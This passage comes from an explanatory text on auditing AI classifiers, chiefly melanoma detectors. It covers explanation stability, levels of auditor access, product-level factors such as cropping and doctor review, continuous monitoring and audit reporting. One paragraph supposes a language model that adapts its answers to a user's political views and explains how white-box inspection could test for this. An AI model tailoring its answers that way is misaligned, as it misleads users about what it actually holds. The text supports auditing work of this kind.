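For each behaviour, they randomly divided the images into two groups, explained each group separately and listed the most frequent explanations from each. They then divided the number of explanations in both lists by the number in at least one. For example, if two lists of five share four explanations, the result is 4/6, or 0.67. They report that the most frequent explanations were stable in most cases, for both correct answers and errors. Longer explanations matched less often, partly because two explanations that differ in one concept count as completely different.

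Canizales and colleagues argue convincingly that such agreement could hardly arise by chance, since there are thousands of possible explanations. But both groups used the same vocabulary, map and method of erasing, so a flaw in any of these would produce the same wrong explanation twice. Some of the most widely applicable explanations are strange. One classifier supposedly relied on "fairy" and "coal" to recognize farmland in satellite images, and an explanation for ships included "sausage". The classifier may use something odd, or the map may have attached the wrong name to a sensible feature.

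The researchers also excluded images whose classification changed even when they erased nothing, which can happen because translating the activations into concepts and back loses information. The stable explanations therefore apply to the images the concepts could represent, and may not hold for the rest.

To save time, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the answer away from the original one. The classifier that raises an alarm when an image contains exactly one of ink and hair breaks this assumption. It raises no alarm for an image with both. Erasing both leaves that answer unchanged, so the program would report that neither concept matters, although erasing only one would trigger the alarm. Canizales and colleagues provide evidence that the assumption holds for their classifiers, but an auditor would have to check it again for another model.

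### What more access adds

The claims an audit can support depend partly on how much of the model the auditor may inspect. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access, including "outside-the-box" access to documents and data about the system's development and use.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Example for a melanoma classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Measure error rates and concept effects, and search for failures by trial | Count false alarms with and without ink |
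| White-box | Use gradients to search for failures, examine internal activations, retrain the model | Search the latent space for a small change that turns a benign answer into a malignant one |
| Documentary (outside-the-box) | Read code, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Check whether ink was more common in the training images of melanomas |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is too weak for a rigorous audit. The results depend heavily on which inputs the auditor thinks to try, and rare failures are hard to find without gradients. The auditor can't examine the parts of a system separately, for example to see whether a filter is blocking bad answers that the model still produces. The audited party may also treat the auditor's queries differently from those of ordinary users.

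White-box access can provide evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who suspects that a language model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Black-box tests can only compare examples. Showing that the model's activations don't reveal whether the user is conservative or liberal would be stronger evidence that the model can't adapt its answers this way. An auditor could similarly test whether a melanoma classifier's activations reveal skin tone. However, failing to find it might only mean that the method was too weak, and finding it would not prove that the classifier uses it.

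Developers worry that closer inspection could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run their tests through an interface that never releases the model's weights, or work in a secure room at the company, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Confidentiality agreements and penalties could further reduce the risk, as they do in financial auditing. In its 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act, Google argued that other methods, such as testing inputs and outputs, would always be better than source code access for verifying a system's performance. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

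Google's position is reasonable for some claims. The rate of false alarms depends only on the classifier's answers, so an auditor with enough random cases gains little from seeing its weights. The case for more access is much stronger when the claim is that a model never does something or relies only on the factors named, or when someone has to find the cause of a fault. Even then, white-box access doesn't guarantee an answer. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that thorough analysis of large networks remains an unsolved problem, and TCAV, a white-box method, failed on some of Rahman and colleagues' positive controls.

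### From the model to the product

The model is only one part of the product that patients and doctors use. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 about audits that consider how an AI system's parts work together or how the system fits its surroundings. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

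Davis and colleagues cite DeGrave and colleagues' audit as an example of researchers claiming to audit AI systems while measuring only a model's performance. The criticism is partly fair, because DeGrave and colleagues ran the two apps' networks on existing photographs and so didn't test the phone's camera, the app's instructions or what users do with the answer. But their colour test did address one factor outside the model, the camera's white balance.

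Preprocessing, meaning anything done to an image before it reaches the model, can greatly change an audit's findings. In the skin-marking study, cropping the photographs removed almost all the false alarms. An audit of the network on full photographs would therefore greatly overestimate false alarms in an app that crops tightly around the lesion. It could also underestimate errors in an app that compresses photographs until the pigment pattern disappears.

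The people who use a model's answer also change the outcome. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of melanomas and raises false alarms on 15% of benign lesions. A doctor reviews every alarm and dismisses two-thirds of the false ones, but also a tenth of the correct ones. Together they catch only 85.5% of melanomas, with false alarms on 5% of benign lesions. An audit of the classifier alone would reveal neither figure. Staff using one child welfare tool that Davis and colleagues discuss can accept or override its risk score, so an audit has to cover the staff's decisions too.

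Updates are also a problem because an audit applies to only one version of a system. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, even retraining the same type of network changed the pigmentation effect. A company that builds on another firm's model may also have little control over changes to it. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add that a company may have to fix a deployed system too quickly to retrain the model fully. The fixed product then needs new tests, at least for the concepts the fix might affect.

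An unchanged product can perform differently if its patients or their photographs change. The skin-marking study found a specificity of 84.1% without ink and 45.8% with it. At those rates, overall specificity would be about 82% in a clinic where 5% of benign lesions have ink. If the clinic started marking half of them, it would fall to about 65%, and the product would no longer meet a required minimum of 80%. A concept-level audit lets the clinic recalculate overall specificity for its new mix of cases, which a single overall figure does not, provided that the rates with and without ink stay the same.

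Vadlamani and colleagues propose to treat auditing as continuous monitoring. The auditor would keep estimating the risk that a system violates a stated limit, rather than certify it once, and would intervene when the risk became too high. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test the approach on a product. They mention the obstacle that correct answers often arrive late or not at all. Doctors rarely take a biopsy of a lesion that seems harmless, so a missed melanoma may take months to be discovered. A clinic could, however, monitor the share of photographs with ink daily, because measuring it requires no diagnosis.

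Another question is which uses an audit should cover. An app's maker may say that it works only for close, well-lit photographs, but many users will take poor ones. If the auditor excludes the poor photographs, the result describes only the product's intended use, but including them may lead the maker to object that misuse isn't the app's fault.

### What an audit report has to state

People can disagree about an audit even when they have the same data. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Its developer replied that a given score meant the same risk of reoffending for both groups. The two sides had applied different standards of fairness, so readers would have learned very little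 from a report that called the tool simply "fair" or "unfair".

Casper and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their access and methods, because readers can't interpret the results otherwise. For a concept-level audit, the report needs to state at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The exact global claim, the standard it has to meet and the stated risk of error |
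| Object | The version of the model, the preprocessing, the alarm threshold and any human review, and which of these the auditor tested |
| Cases | The population, the sampling frame, the dates and every exclusion |
| Concepts | The definition of each concept, what stayed fixed when it changed, and known concepts that the auditor did not test |
| Instrument | How the auditor measured or changed the concepts, with the results for positive controls and null classifiers |
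| Access | What the auditor could see, and what the audited party knew about the tests beforehand |
| Results | The spread of individual effects as well as the average, the results for each group and the interactions tested |

An auditor of a product in use should also report when the result will stop being valid. It obviously may not hold after the model is updated, but the auditor can often calculate other limits. For example, if the required specificity is 80%, the error rates from the skin-marking study imply that the result would no longer hold once more than about 11% of benign lesions had ink on them.
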